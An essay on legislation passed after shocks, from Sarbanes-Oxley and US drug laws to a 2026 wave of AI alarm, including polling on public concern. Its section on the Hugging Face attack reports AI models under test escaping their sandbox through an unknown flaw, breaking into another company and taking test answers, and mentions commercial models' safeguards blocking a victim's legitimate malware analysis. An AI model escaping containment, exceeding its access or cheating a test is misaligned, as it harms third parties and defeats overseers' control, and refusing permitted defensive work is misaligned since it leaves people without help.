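Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, reject both parts of Romano's case, that Congress did substantial harm by acting in haste and that research failed to support the four provisions. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, concedes that the Act was unevenly drafted and that Congress skipped some of the usual vetting, but thinks the law improved how companies are run.

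Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 studies in *SOX after Ten Years* and could not say whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had done more good than harm. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but there was only weak evidence that the Act was responsible. The Act's costs fell after regulators relaxed the auditing standard for section 404 in 2007, and most respondents to a large SEC survey said the changes had cut their costs by at least a quarter. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the section 404 audit.

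Romano objects that Congress put detailed rules in a statute, which is much harder to revise than the rules of stock exchanges or the SEC. Coates and Srinivasan point out that Congress also created a new regulator for auditors and gave it the power to relax section 404's requirements, so the Act itself provided for the later correction. Both points are fair because they concern different parts of the Act. A hasty mistake does much less damage if an agency can correct it without waiting for another law.

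### The drug laws of 1938 and 1962

American drug law is a more encouraging example of acting after a disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of a new antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. The company had not tested the product for toxicity, and no law required it to. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which President Roosevelt signed in June 1938, made companies show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

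Congress passed the bill within a year of the deaths but had been working on it for much longer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to replace a weak law from 1906, and a Senate committee held hearings in December 1933. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year struggle between interest groups over the bill. According to the FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, reformers wanted food standards, control over cosmetics and medical devices, a ban on false claims for medicines, and a clear right to inspect factories. The poisoning pushed the bill through Congress and led legislators to strengthen its rules on drugs. The new safety rule was a sensible response, because even a crude test on animals would probably have exposed the poison.

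The 1962 law had much less to do with the disaster that got it passed. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought that medicines cost too much and that their advertising misled people. Few of his colleagues were interested. Then doctors linked thalidomide, a sedative that many women had taken for morning sickness, to severe birth defects in thousands of European children. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market. When *The Washington Post* published her story in 1962, Congress returned to Kefauver's bill. Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The new law made companies wait for the FDA's approval and prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

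But *New Rules for New Drugs* notes that nobody had doubted that thalidomide worked. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, an excerpt from an article attacking the law, adds that the FDA could have rejected the drug under the 1938 rules. The full article, published by the Cato Institute, quotes two drug researchers who think even the 1962 rules would not have stopped the drug. Laboratories rarely used the strain of rodent that would have revealed the birth defects, and clinical trials were probably too small to detect them.

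These are good reasons to doubt that the law was designed to prevent another thalidomide, but they do not make it a bad law. Under the old rules, Kelsey had to keep finding grounds to object before each deadline, and a less stubborn reviewer might have let the drug through. Requiring proof that a drug works also protects patients from useless medicines, though critics have long argued that it delays useful ones. Congress may even have done too little. Greene and Podolsky point out in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* that Congress cut provisions from the bill, and that many of the problems those provisions addressed are still with us.

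### Six predictions

These cases suggest six predictions about laws passed after a shock, although some need amending. Except for the gun study, the evidence comes mainly from events that did lead to a law.

After a shock, legislators will introduce many more bills than they pass. In Luca and colleagues' data, the average state passed about 2.6 gun laws a year, and the number rose by 9% after a mass shooting. That rise, which may be due to chance, is about a quarter of a law, compared with 2.4 extra bills. Most bills fail in quiet years too, so a test of the prediction should check whether a shock increases bills by more than it increases laws. The prediction will probably fail where a government controls parliament and can pass its own bill, as in Britain.

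A law that passes quickly will mostly reuse existing proposals, as Sarbanes-Oxley, Superfund and both drug laws did. Individual clauses may still be new, such as Sarbanes-Oxley's ban on loans to executives. Enron's collapse also helped Congress pass a stalled campaign finance bill, though nobody claimed that the company's political donations had caused the collapse. But Kingdon thought that successful national reforms usually recombine old ideas, with or without a crisis, so an old proposal in a law is not evidence that legislators rushed the law.

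Clauses written after a shock are likely to target its most vivid feature, while clauses written earlier are likely to target whatever already worried the people who wrote them. Britain's dog law and the 1938 safety rule targeted the vivid feature, but much of Sarbanes-Oxley and the 1962 rule on effectiveness did not. In 1921, after farm prices had collapsed, Congress regulated trading in grain futures because farm groups had long blamed speculators, though Romano argues that a glut of grain caused the collapse.

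The law will outlast the alarm, though it may weaken. The Dangerous Dogs Act is still in force after 35 years, and Sarbanes-Oxley was almost intact after ten. In a later paper, Romano points out that opponents of Sarbanes-Oxley needed 60 votes in the Senate to change it, which helps explain why they got more from the SEC than from Congress. Enforcement can fade sooner than the law, as it did with the Dangerous Dogs Act, and a measure with an expiry date can lapse, as Superfund's tax did. Anyone who checks only whether the statute still exists will overestimate how much of the original policy has survived.

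Organised industry will shape the details of the law, but sometimes only after it has passed. The economists Law and Libecap, quoted in Kracov (2022), concluded that producers, consumers and officials all shaped the 1906 food and drug law to their own benefit. In 2002, however, the disgrace of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, left business and the accounting profession with little bargaining power. They bargained more successfully once companies could complain about actual costs. Industry's influence may therefore be easier to find in exemptions and agency rules than in the original statute. Other organised groups can have as much influence, as the gun laws show.

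The last prediction is that a law's quality depends more on preparation than on speed. This is plausible, but none of these studies compares the quality of fast and slow laws on a common scale. The 1938 Act supports it, since Congress had debated most of the bill for years before it acted on the poisoning. Sarbanes-Oxley fits less well. Its supporters were well prepared, but Romano complains that Congress adopted their proposals without checking them. She thinks little better of the securities laws of the 1930s, which followed years of Senate hearings. In her view, those hearings blamed fraud and manipulation for a slump caused mainly by mistakes in monetary policy.

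Having a proposal ready makes it easier to pass, whether or not it is good. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects gun-control groups to be readier with specific policies after future shootings, but those policies may not work. Balleisen raises the possibility of permanent, independent bodies to investigate crises, modeled on the NTSB. They could help legislators choose between proposals if legislators were willing to wait for the findings, which they were not after Flight 800. A narrower version of the prediction is more convincing: a quick law is more likely to turn out well if someone has tested its main provisions beforehand, or if an agency can correct them afterwards.

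## The wave of alarm about AI from July to December 2026

Three events drove a wave of alarm about AI in the second half of 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. In September, an employee's resignation from Anthropic drew over 100 million views. In late November, a rumour spread that unreleased AI had broken RSA, the encryption behind much of online banking and messaging. The break-in happened, the resignation publicised one insider's forecast, and the rumour was an unverified claim, so they should be judged separately. Only the rumour clearly spread as a cascade, though it was closer to the truth than some early critics thought. By December 4, Congress had passed none of the three main bills that the alarm might have helped.

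### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 9 and 13, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in real programs into working attacks. To find the upper limit of the models' abilities, the company switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity and made the models less likely to refuse. It mistakenly believed it had also cut them off from the internet.

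The models found a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's test environment and used it to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, and took answers to the test from its database. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal."

On July 16, Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an attack run entirely by an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of actions on its own). The company did not know whose agent it was. The agent had left a log of more than 17,000 events and reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, and on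 July 21 OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it had never meant to release.

This does not look much like a cascade, because the evidence justified considerable new concern. Well-informed people already knew that AI models could hack. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, noted that in May the best model had completed 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. The attack also showed that a leading company could lose control of its models during a test, and that those models could find and attack a real target nobody had chosen for them. But OpenAI had assigned the models hacking tasks and removed their safeguards, so the attack is much weaker evidence about what ChatGPT would do for an ordinary customer.

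The story also kept growing because investigators kept publishing facts. On July 28, OpenAI disclosed that the models had used accounts on four other online services during the attack. It also said it had deactivated the prototype and found nothing else as serious. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face had released a 23-page report by the next day, and security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI hard to say more. OpenAI had also brought in outside reviewers. When attention rises for two weeks while new findings come out, people may simply be learning from them.

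No later correction showed that the first reports were false. Nobody seems to have polled security experts anonymously, so it is unclear whether their private opinions differed from their public ones. But OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" even though it had strong reasons to play down an embarrassing failure.

Some people imagined something worse than what had happened. One reader commented under Hugging Face's disclosure that the incident was the plot of *Terminator 2*. In that film, machines set out to destroy humanity, whereas OpenAI's models were cheating on a test. This difference should reassure people only a little, because an AI system can evidently do serious damage while pursuing a harmless goal.

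OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, as it later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. This second failure may have been much smaller than the one in July, but it makes the July failure harder to dismiss as a freak accident.

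### A resignation with 100 million views

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on September 8. The resignation is harder to judge than the attack because people spread a forecast, which nobody can check until the predicted time comes.

The number of views is evidence that the story spread, but not of how many people it convinced. Someone who scrolls past the same post five times may count as five views. By contrast, about 40 million people watched the *60 Minutes* broadcast about Alar. Even if 100 million different people had read about Coxon's resignation, they would all have learned of one person's judgement.

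A single employee's judgement can be valuable if they have seen things outsiders haven't, such as unreleased models or worrying test results. Someone who resigns also gives up more than someone who posts a warning, so resigning is better evidence of sincerity. And someone who has left no longer has to hide any worries to protect their career at the company.

On the other hand, any large company will have a few employees who are far more worried than the rest. If one of them resigns, it can be news around the world, while contented employees who stay get no coverage. A single resignation is therefore weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks. An anonymous survey of staff at the leading AI companies would be much better evidence, and would also help show whether their private opinions differ from what they say in public.

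The other three tests are also inconclusive. Reasonable people can disagree about how much to trust an insider's forecast, and so about whether the concern exceeded the new evidence. So many views in a short time suggest that people were passing the story to one another, and a public view count might persuade later readers that the warning must be important. But readers may also have judged for themselves that the warning was convincing. Alarm about a forecast can outlast many objections because no investigation can settle whether the forecast is right.

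Public figures responded within days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12. On September 14, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax," as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an order on AI on September 18, and a group of attorneys general wrote a letter. Coxon's resignation may have influenced the timing of these responses more than their aims, since governors' orders usually take time to draft and the attack on Hugging Face had already given politicians a reason to act.

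Trump's remark was also about a particular danger, that AI will destroy humanity. Nobody has shown that it will, and a president can reasonably doubt it. But "hoax" implies that people invented the fear, and the attack in July really happened.

### The rumour that AI had broken RSA

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. In RSA-2048, a standard version, that number has 617 digits. A powerful enough quantum computer could find the primes, but none exists yet. Governments are already moving to "post-quantum" encryption, which they hope will resist such a computer, because spies can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them later.

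According to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), the rumour grew out of speculation in October about AI's results in mathematics, followed by anonymous posts in November. Then Scott Aaronson, a well-known computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote about it on his blog. He thought AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography and predicted that some of the new methods would break systems in use. He trusted his sources but had not seen the work.

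| Date | What happened | New evidence that RSA was broken |
|---|---|---|
| November 16 | Anthropic privately shares results with several cryptographers | None, since the results concern other systems |
| November 25 | Aaronson writes about the "bombshells" | Second-hand hints about unnamed systems |
| November 27 | Aaronson writes that the one breakthrough he has specific information about poses no imminent danger | None |
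| November 29 | Twenty-one cryptographers launch a group to review AI discoveries | None |
| November 29–30 | Elon Musk says he has heard the RSA rumour from a few people | None |
| November 30 | Germany's cybersecurity agency says it is reviewing the claim | None |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes four papers | None |

This is a very clear example of an informational cascade. A famous expert passed on what others had told him, people read more into it than he had said, and each repetition made the claim look better supported. The few people Musk referred to may well have been repeating one another. The German agency was doing its job by checking the claim, but the check became news. The headline of *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) also said that the agency "warns RSA may have been cracked," though the agency had said only that its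 experts were reviewing the claim.

The rumour had some basis, though. Experts who knew part of the truth were bound by confidentiality or chose to tease. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had seen a "very significant" result, but that it did not concern RSA. Charles Hoskinson, who had also been briefed, posted a cryptographic hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) recounts with some amusement in *Now It Can Be Told* that someone then used AI models to guess the title. An Anthropic engineer shared a link to a statement that the review group had not yet published.

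The gap between what experts said publicly and what they knew is poor evidence of social pressure, because they were keeping a secret. Their knowledge also partly supported the alarm and partly undercut it, since those who had seen the work knew that there was a real discovery but that it was not the one people feared.

### What the papers showed

Anthropic's main paper is about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the American government's new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on certain lattice problems being hard even for a quantum computer. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum method that solves large instances of some of these problems much faster than anyone expected. The paper doesn't affect RSA, which depends on a different problem.

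The result is important in theory but of no use to a hacker today. In the simplest case, the number of steps grows roughly like n raised to the power log n, where n measures the size of each block of the lattice. With the best earlier methods, it grew exponentially, which is far faster. The formula leaves out multipliers in the exponent, so it can't be used to work out how many steps an attack on the standards, which use n = 256, would take. With a multiplier of 1 and logarithms to base 2, an attack would need 256 to the power 8, or 2⁶⁴, steps, which is within reach of a big computing centre. A multiplier of 16 would raise that to 2¹⁰²⁴.

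The new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks would need much less computation than this and are already impractical. The standards also gain strength by adding blocks while n stays at 256, so a method that does well as n grows threatens them less than it sounds. The group expected others to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether the improvements would ever make it practical.

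Experts therefore gave very different summaries without contradicting each other. Aaronson told his readers that some of the main forms of post-quantum encryption were not really post-quantum. That is fair if the term means that the underlying problem should stay hard for a quantum computer as the problem grows. CIRG told organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer would break the old systems with far less effort. A few hours earlier, Schneier (2026) had explained in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that a result can be a bombshell to researchers without letting anyone read real messages. Readers might well have panicked if they saw only Aaronson's sentence, or wondered why others were worried if they saw only CIRG's.

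The correction came very fast compared with those in earlier scares. It took four years for Flight 800, whereas Anthropic published its papers five days after Aaronson's first post. Martin (2026) reported on December 1, in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, that social media claims about RSA were false. But Aaronson's clarification on November 27 had not stopped the rumour. Musk repeated it two or three days later, and it also appeared in headlines. A careful blog post may not be enough, because a correction evidently has to reach the people repeating the claim.

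### When the sceptics were too quick

On December 1 the correction seemed complete. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) called the episode irresponsible rumour-mongering and pointed out that useful quantum computers do not exist, which was a good reason not to panic over Anthropic's lattice paper.

The next day, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." They added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat." Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that it was unclear whether the announcement referred to Anthropic's papers, since the NSA spoke of several companies and left the lattice standards unchanged.

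Unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) stresses that these findings were distinct from the published papers. On December 6, the two companies confirmed that their models had made the discoveries behind the NSA's warning. They said they would not publish their methods and would switch their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). In a joint statement, they also said there was no immediate threat to the public, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026).

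In November, people conflated two claims. The first was that AI companies had important discoveries about encryption that they had not disclosed. This was true, and there was decent evidence for it at the time, since Aaronson had several sources and earlier rumours about AI's mathematical results had mostly proved correct. The second was that someone had broken RSA-2048, which no public evidence supports. In its guidance, the NSA does not say that anyone has broken or weakened any particular algorithm, and it recommends 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot be upgraded yet. That would be odd advice if the agency thought RSA was broken in general, although it does not settle whether RSA-2048 has been broken.

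So the specific rumour went well beyond the evidence, but the general suspicion did not. Testing whether alarm outlasted the correction is also misleading here, because someone who was still worried on December 3, after hearing that the RSA story was false, might have been stubborn or might have read the government's announcement.

The secrecy rules out the usual remedy, a test with public results. The companies may be right that publishing would help attackers, but outsiders now have to take their word that the weaknesses are real and that they aren't urgent. The government agencies agree with the companies, which helps somewhat, but their assessment may rest partly on what the companies told them.

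### Who was promoting what

Almost everyone involved in these events pointed to the examples that suited their existing views. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose business is sharing models openly, said that the July attack proved what the company had "long believed," that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. OpenAI used its account of the same attack to invite other companies to apply for access to its cybersecurity models. Both companies may be right, but they already held these views before the attack.

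The incident also provided an argument against some safety rules. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying malicious code from a criminal writing it. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Willison thought this was the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making software less secure. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards. Opponents of regulation could still cite the incident as evidence that restrictions helped the attacker, while supporters could point out that a company had turned its safeguards off and lost control.

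Those opponents also have money. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigns for light national rules in place of stricter state ones. Its backers may sincerely believe that strict rules would give China the lead, but they would also lose money if those rules passed. Trump used the same method as the campaigners he criticised when he gave the fear a memorable name, though he was trying to calm people.

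Foreign governments have an interest too. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026), an article in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), asked whether the companies would have disclosed their results promptly without the leaks. It also warned that AI could become a secret weapon for breaking other countries' codes. Both concerns suit the Chinese government, but they are reasonable, given that the NSA spies on foreign communications.

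Company leaders are the hardest to classify. A chief executive who warns that AI is dangerous also implies that the company's products are powerful, which may impress investors and customers. He may also favour rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Some people therefore suspect that the companies orchestrated the whole wave of alarm.

The suspicion has some basis, because the announcement was clearly planned. People who knew about Anthropic's results hinted at them for days before the company published them, and one hint came from an Anthropic engineer. The review group appeared the day before the papers, and its members were largely the same people who had attended a closed meeting at MIT on November 17. The programme for that meeting reportedly included a session on Anthropic's results, which the organisers later renamed "Discussion."

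But a company can plan an announcement about a danger without having invented the danger. Anthropic gave its results to outside cryptographers on November 16, nine days before Aaronson's post, so that they could check them before the public saw them, which is normal practice for a security flaw. Anthropic also said that its results had no practical consequences for today's security, and in December both companies said that there was no immediate threat. Those statements would be strange if the aim was to frighten people. It is even less plausible that the attack on Hugging Face was staged. OpenAI would have had to commit what looked like a crime against Hugging Face and then admit it, and Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

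The companies probably had real evidence and also knew how to benefit from it. Outsiders had their own evidence of the attack and the encryption research, which answers the charge that the companies invented them. Hugging Face had its logs, and the cryptographers had the papers. This answer is much weaker for Coxon's resignation, because insiders being right about mathematics in November does not make another insider right about the future of AI. People who treat the three events as a single vindication and people who call them all a hoax both make the mistake of judging the events together.

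### Three bills and no law

By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law, although legislators had passed narrower rules on issues such as deepfakes.

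| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, revised version | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

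The MONITOR Act's approval rule would probably have done little to stop the prototype's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype and the attack happened during internal testing. Evaluators working inside the company, as under the SAFE AI Act, could have asked whether the test environment was secure. They might also have missed the flaw, since OpenAI's own engineers did.

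The draft's liability rule fits the July attack unusually well. One company was responsible and there is a log of 17,000 events, so the rule should cause less delay than Superfund's rules did. But Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to keep quiet, just as Superfund gave some companies a reason to hide their dumps. The rule would therefore work much better alongside a duty to report such incidents.

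Congress does not seem to have panicked. Nearly five months after the attack, it had produced proposals but passed no law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, so even if Congress had passed it in January 2027, they would not have applied until about July 2028, two years after the attack. That delay may be a sensible time to prepare, or far too long if AI keeps improving quickly.

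The government moved faster on encryption, where it already had a plan. In June, before any of these events, Trump had signed an order giving federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. On December 2, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up. This fits the pattern of earlier shocks, in which a sudden alarm pushed through something officials had already prepared. It is hard to call the NSA's advice an overreaction, because Britain's cybersecurity agency and CIRG both recommended continuing the same transition, and the case for it does not depend on whether the RSA rumour was true.

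Some of the response may have bypassed Congress. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on December 6 that the agency had been working behind the scenes to slow AI down, and compared this to a secret regulatory regime. Secrecy can be justified when publicity would help attackers, but it also prevents opponents from reading a policy, testifying against it and proposing amendments, as they can with the three bills.

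## Whether public concern moves after AI incidents

Americans were already worried about AI before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their lives was almost the same in late September, after the attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, as it had been in March. Opinion had moved much more in earlier periods, mostly as chatbots spread, people began to fear for their jobs and companies built data centres.

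### Concern, salience and support for rules

Pollsters measure concern about AI, its salience and support for regulating it, which are easy to confuse. Someone may say AI worries her but seldom think about it, or fear AI but not trust the government to control it.

Voters can worry about AI without ranking it among their top issues. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on June 3, 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, as Jain reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. The title's "don't care" may be too harsh, since some of these voters may not have seen how their vote could affect the risk of extinction, while they could see how it might affect the price of food.

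Every month, Gallup asks people to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list to choose from. Gallup's July results (2026) have no category for AI. The nearest is the advancement of computers and technology, which 1% of people named in April 2026 and under 0.5% named in every other month from January to July. Gallup interviewed 1,200 adults in July, so one more person could turn "under 0.5%" into 1%. Some people who fear losing their jobs to AI may have named unemployment instead, though only 1% named that in July. The interviews ended on July 19, too early to show whether the attack on Hugging Face made AI more prominent in people's minds.

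In September, 86% of Americans said that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A legislator who saw only this figure would probably overestimate how many votes depend on AI regulation.

### Why one poll is not enough

A poll taken after an incident can show how many people are worried, but not whether the incident worried them. In late September, 64% of 2,140 adults told the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC that AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Earlier polls make it less clear that this was a reaction to the summer's events. YouGov (2026) had found 71% saying the same in May, and Fox News had found 59% in January, according to RealClearPolling's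 *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The three polls are not a sound basis for concluding that concern rose or fell, because the pollsters recruited people and worded their questions differently. Concern appears to have risen by 5 points since the January poll but fallen by 7 since the May poll.

Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Song's *Are You Worried Too?* (2026) reports that a September CNN poll of 1,206 adults found 88% fearful and 12% optimistic about AI surpassing human intelligence. Those figures add up to 100%, leaving no one in between. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer to its question about AI in daily life, 37% chose it and 52% said they were more concerned than excited, according to Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). The same public opinion could have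 produced both results.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous, because a person could think extinction very unlikely and still be concerned about it, given how bad it would be. Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes this to mean that most believe there is such a risk, but the result doesn't show how likely they think it is.

An earlier poll with identical wording solves most of these problems, but it can mislead if opinion was already changing. Suppose concern is 40% in January, 43% in March and 46% in May. An incident happens in June, and a July poll finds 49%. Comparing May with July suggests that the incident added 3 points. But concern had been rising 3 points every two months, so it would probably have reached 49% without the incident.

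An interrupted time series deals with this by using many readings. Researchers estimate the trend before the event, project it forward, and check whether later readings depart from it and for how long. The method still can't separate the effects of two events that happen close together, such as the resignation and Trump's "hoax" remark. It works best with a comparison group, such as the states without a recent mass shooting in the study of gun laws, but it is hard to find Americans who missed national news about AI. Suitable data are also scarce. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI cover a single moment, and that two YouGov series are among the few that researchers can follow over time.

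### What the repeated questions found

The most useful long series is from Pew Research Center. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in November 2021 (when the question was worded slightly differently), 38% in December 2022, 52% in summer 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Nearly all of the increase came in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out. The share has hardly moved since then.

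Concern rose by 2 points between the 2025 and 2026 polls, but the margin of error for that change is about 2.4 points, so the true change could be anything from a very small fall to a rise of more than 4 points. The polls' own margins were 1.6 points in 2025, according to the Ohio news site Mahoning Matters, and 1.8 in 2026. Squaring these, adding the squares and taking the square root gives the margin for the change.

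Pew finished its 2026 interviews on June 28, before the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't measure the attack's effect but can serve as a baseline for a later survey. Two other surveys found important changes before the attack became widely known. Gallup and Bentley University interviewed people in May. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year, close to the 40% recorded in 2023. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a University of Pennsylvania survey that questioned largely the same people in early 2026 and again in June and July. The second round ended two days before OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack.

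Quinnipiac's polls are the best test because they covered expected harm in people's daily lives in both March and September. The share expecting more harm than good was 55% in March, by Roser's figures, and 53% in September. The March poll covered 1,397 adults, which would give a margin of error of about 2.6 points for a simple random sample, or perhaps 3.4 after allowing for weighting. If the September poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the change is just under 5 points. The true change was therefore probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3, which makes a large increase unlikely.

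| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading | Spans the July attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 | No |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, May 2026 | No |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 65%, Feb.–Mar. 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 | Mostly before it |
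| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | Yes |
| Technology is the top problem (Gallup) | 1%, April 2026 | Under 0.5%, July 2026 | Mostly before news of it |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | No baseline | 64%, September 2026 | Only after it |
| Government does too little to oversee AI (CNN) | No baseline | 71%, September 2026 | Only after it |

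Some polling does suggest that concern rose quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of Americans taken on September 18–21, less than two weeks after Coxon resigned. That finding is compatible with Quinnipiac's result, because people can come to see the risks of AI as more serious without expecting it to harm them in daily life. The rise may also have begun well before the attack, since YouGov (2025) had already found more people concerned about AI ending the human race than in March 2025.

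Most of these surveys took place mainly online, where respondents have no interviewer to impress, and many respondents still reported concern. Some people may exaggerate their fears in public, but social pressure can't easily explain why so many Americans are worried.

### How Democrats and Republicans changed places

Pew found that 52% of respondents felt more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026, but the percentage changed greatly in some groups. The table gives the percentage for each group.

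| Group | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 52 | 50 | 52 |
| Democrats | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Republicans | 59 | 50 | 49 |
| Aged 18–29 | 42 | 47 | 55 |
| Aged 50–64 | 59 | 52 | 47 |

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021. Between 2023 and 2026, concern fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats. The gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 7 in the last of those years. If each party makes up about half the sample, the margin of error on that growth is roughly 5 points, so the gap probably widened, though perhaps by very little. Age groups also changed places. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that concern is still climbing among people under 30, whereas most of the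 increase among older adults came in the first two years.

Republicans and Democrats had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but by 2026 Republicans had become more favourable and Democrats much less favourable, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026). A single nationwide cascade should have raised concern in both parties, so party cues are a better explanation. Many people have no firm opinion on AI and may adopt the position of politicians they trust. President Trump has promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight of it.

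Attitudes to the government changed in a similar way. *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had overtaken Republicans in doubting that the government could regulate AI effectively. This may have had little to do with AI, since people tend to trust a government more when their own party runs it. In Fox News polls cited by RealClearPolling, the share of all voters confident in federal regulation of AI fell only from 39% in 2023 to 36% in January 2026.

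But party cues can't explain everything. The share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group in Gallup's survey. In September, 63% of Republicans told CNN that the federal government was doing too little to oversee AI, although their own president opposed strict rules. Only about half of the people in each party told AP-NORC that their party was better on AI.

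Age may explain part of the party gap, because young Americans lean Democratic and their concern has grown fastest. There could also be two opposing cascades, with Democrats alarming one another and Republicans reassuring one another. Polls of separate individuals can't distinguish such cascades from people following party cues, because they don't record whom respondents were listening to.

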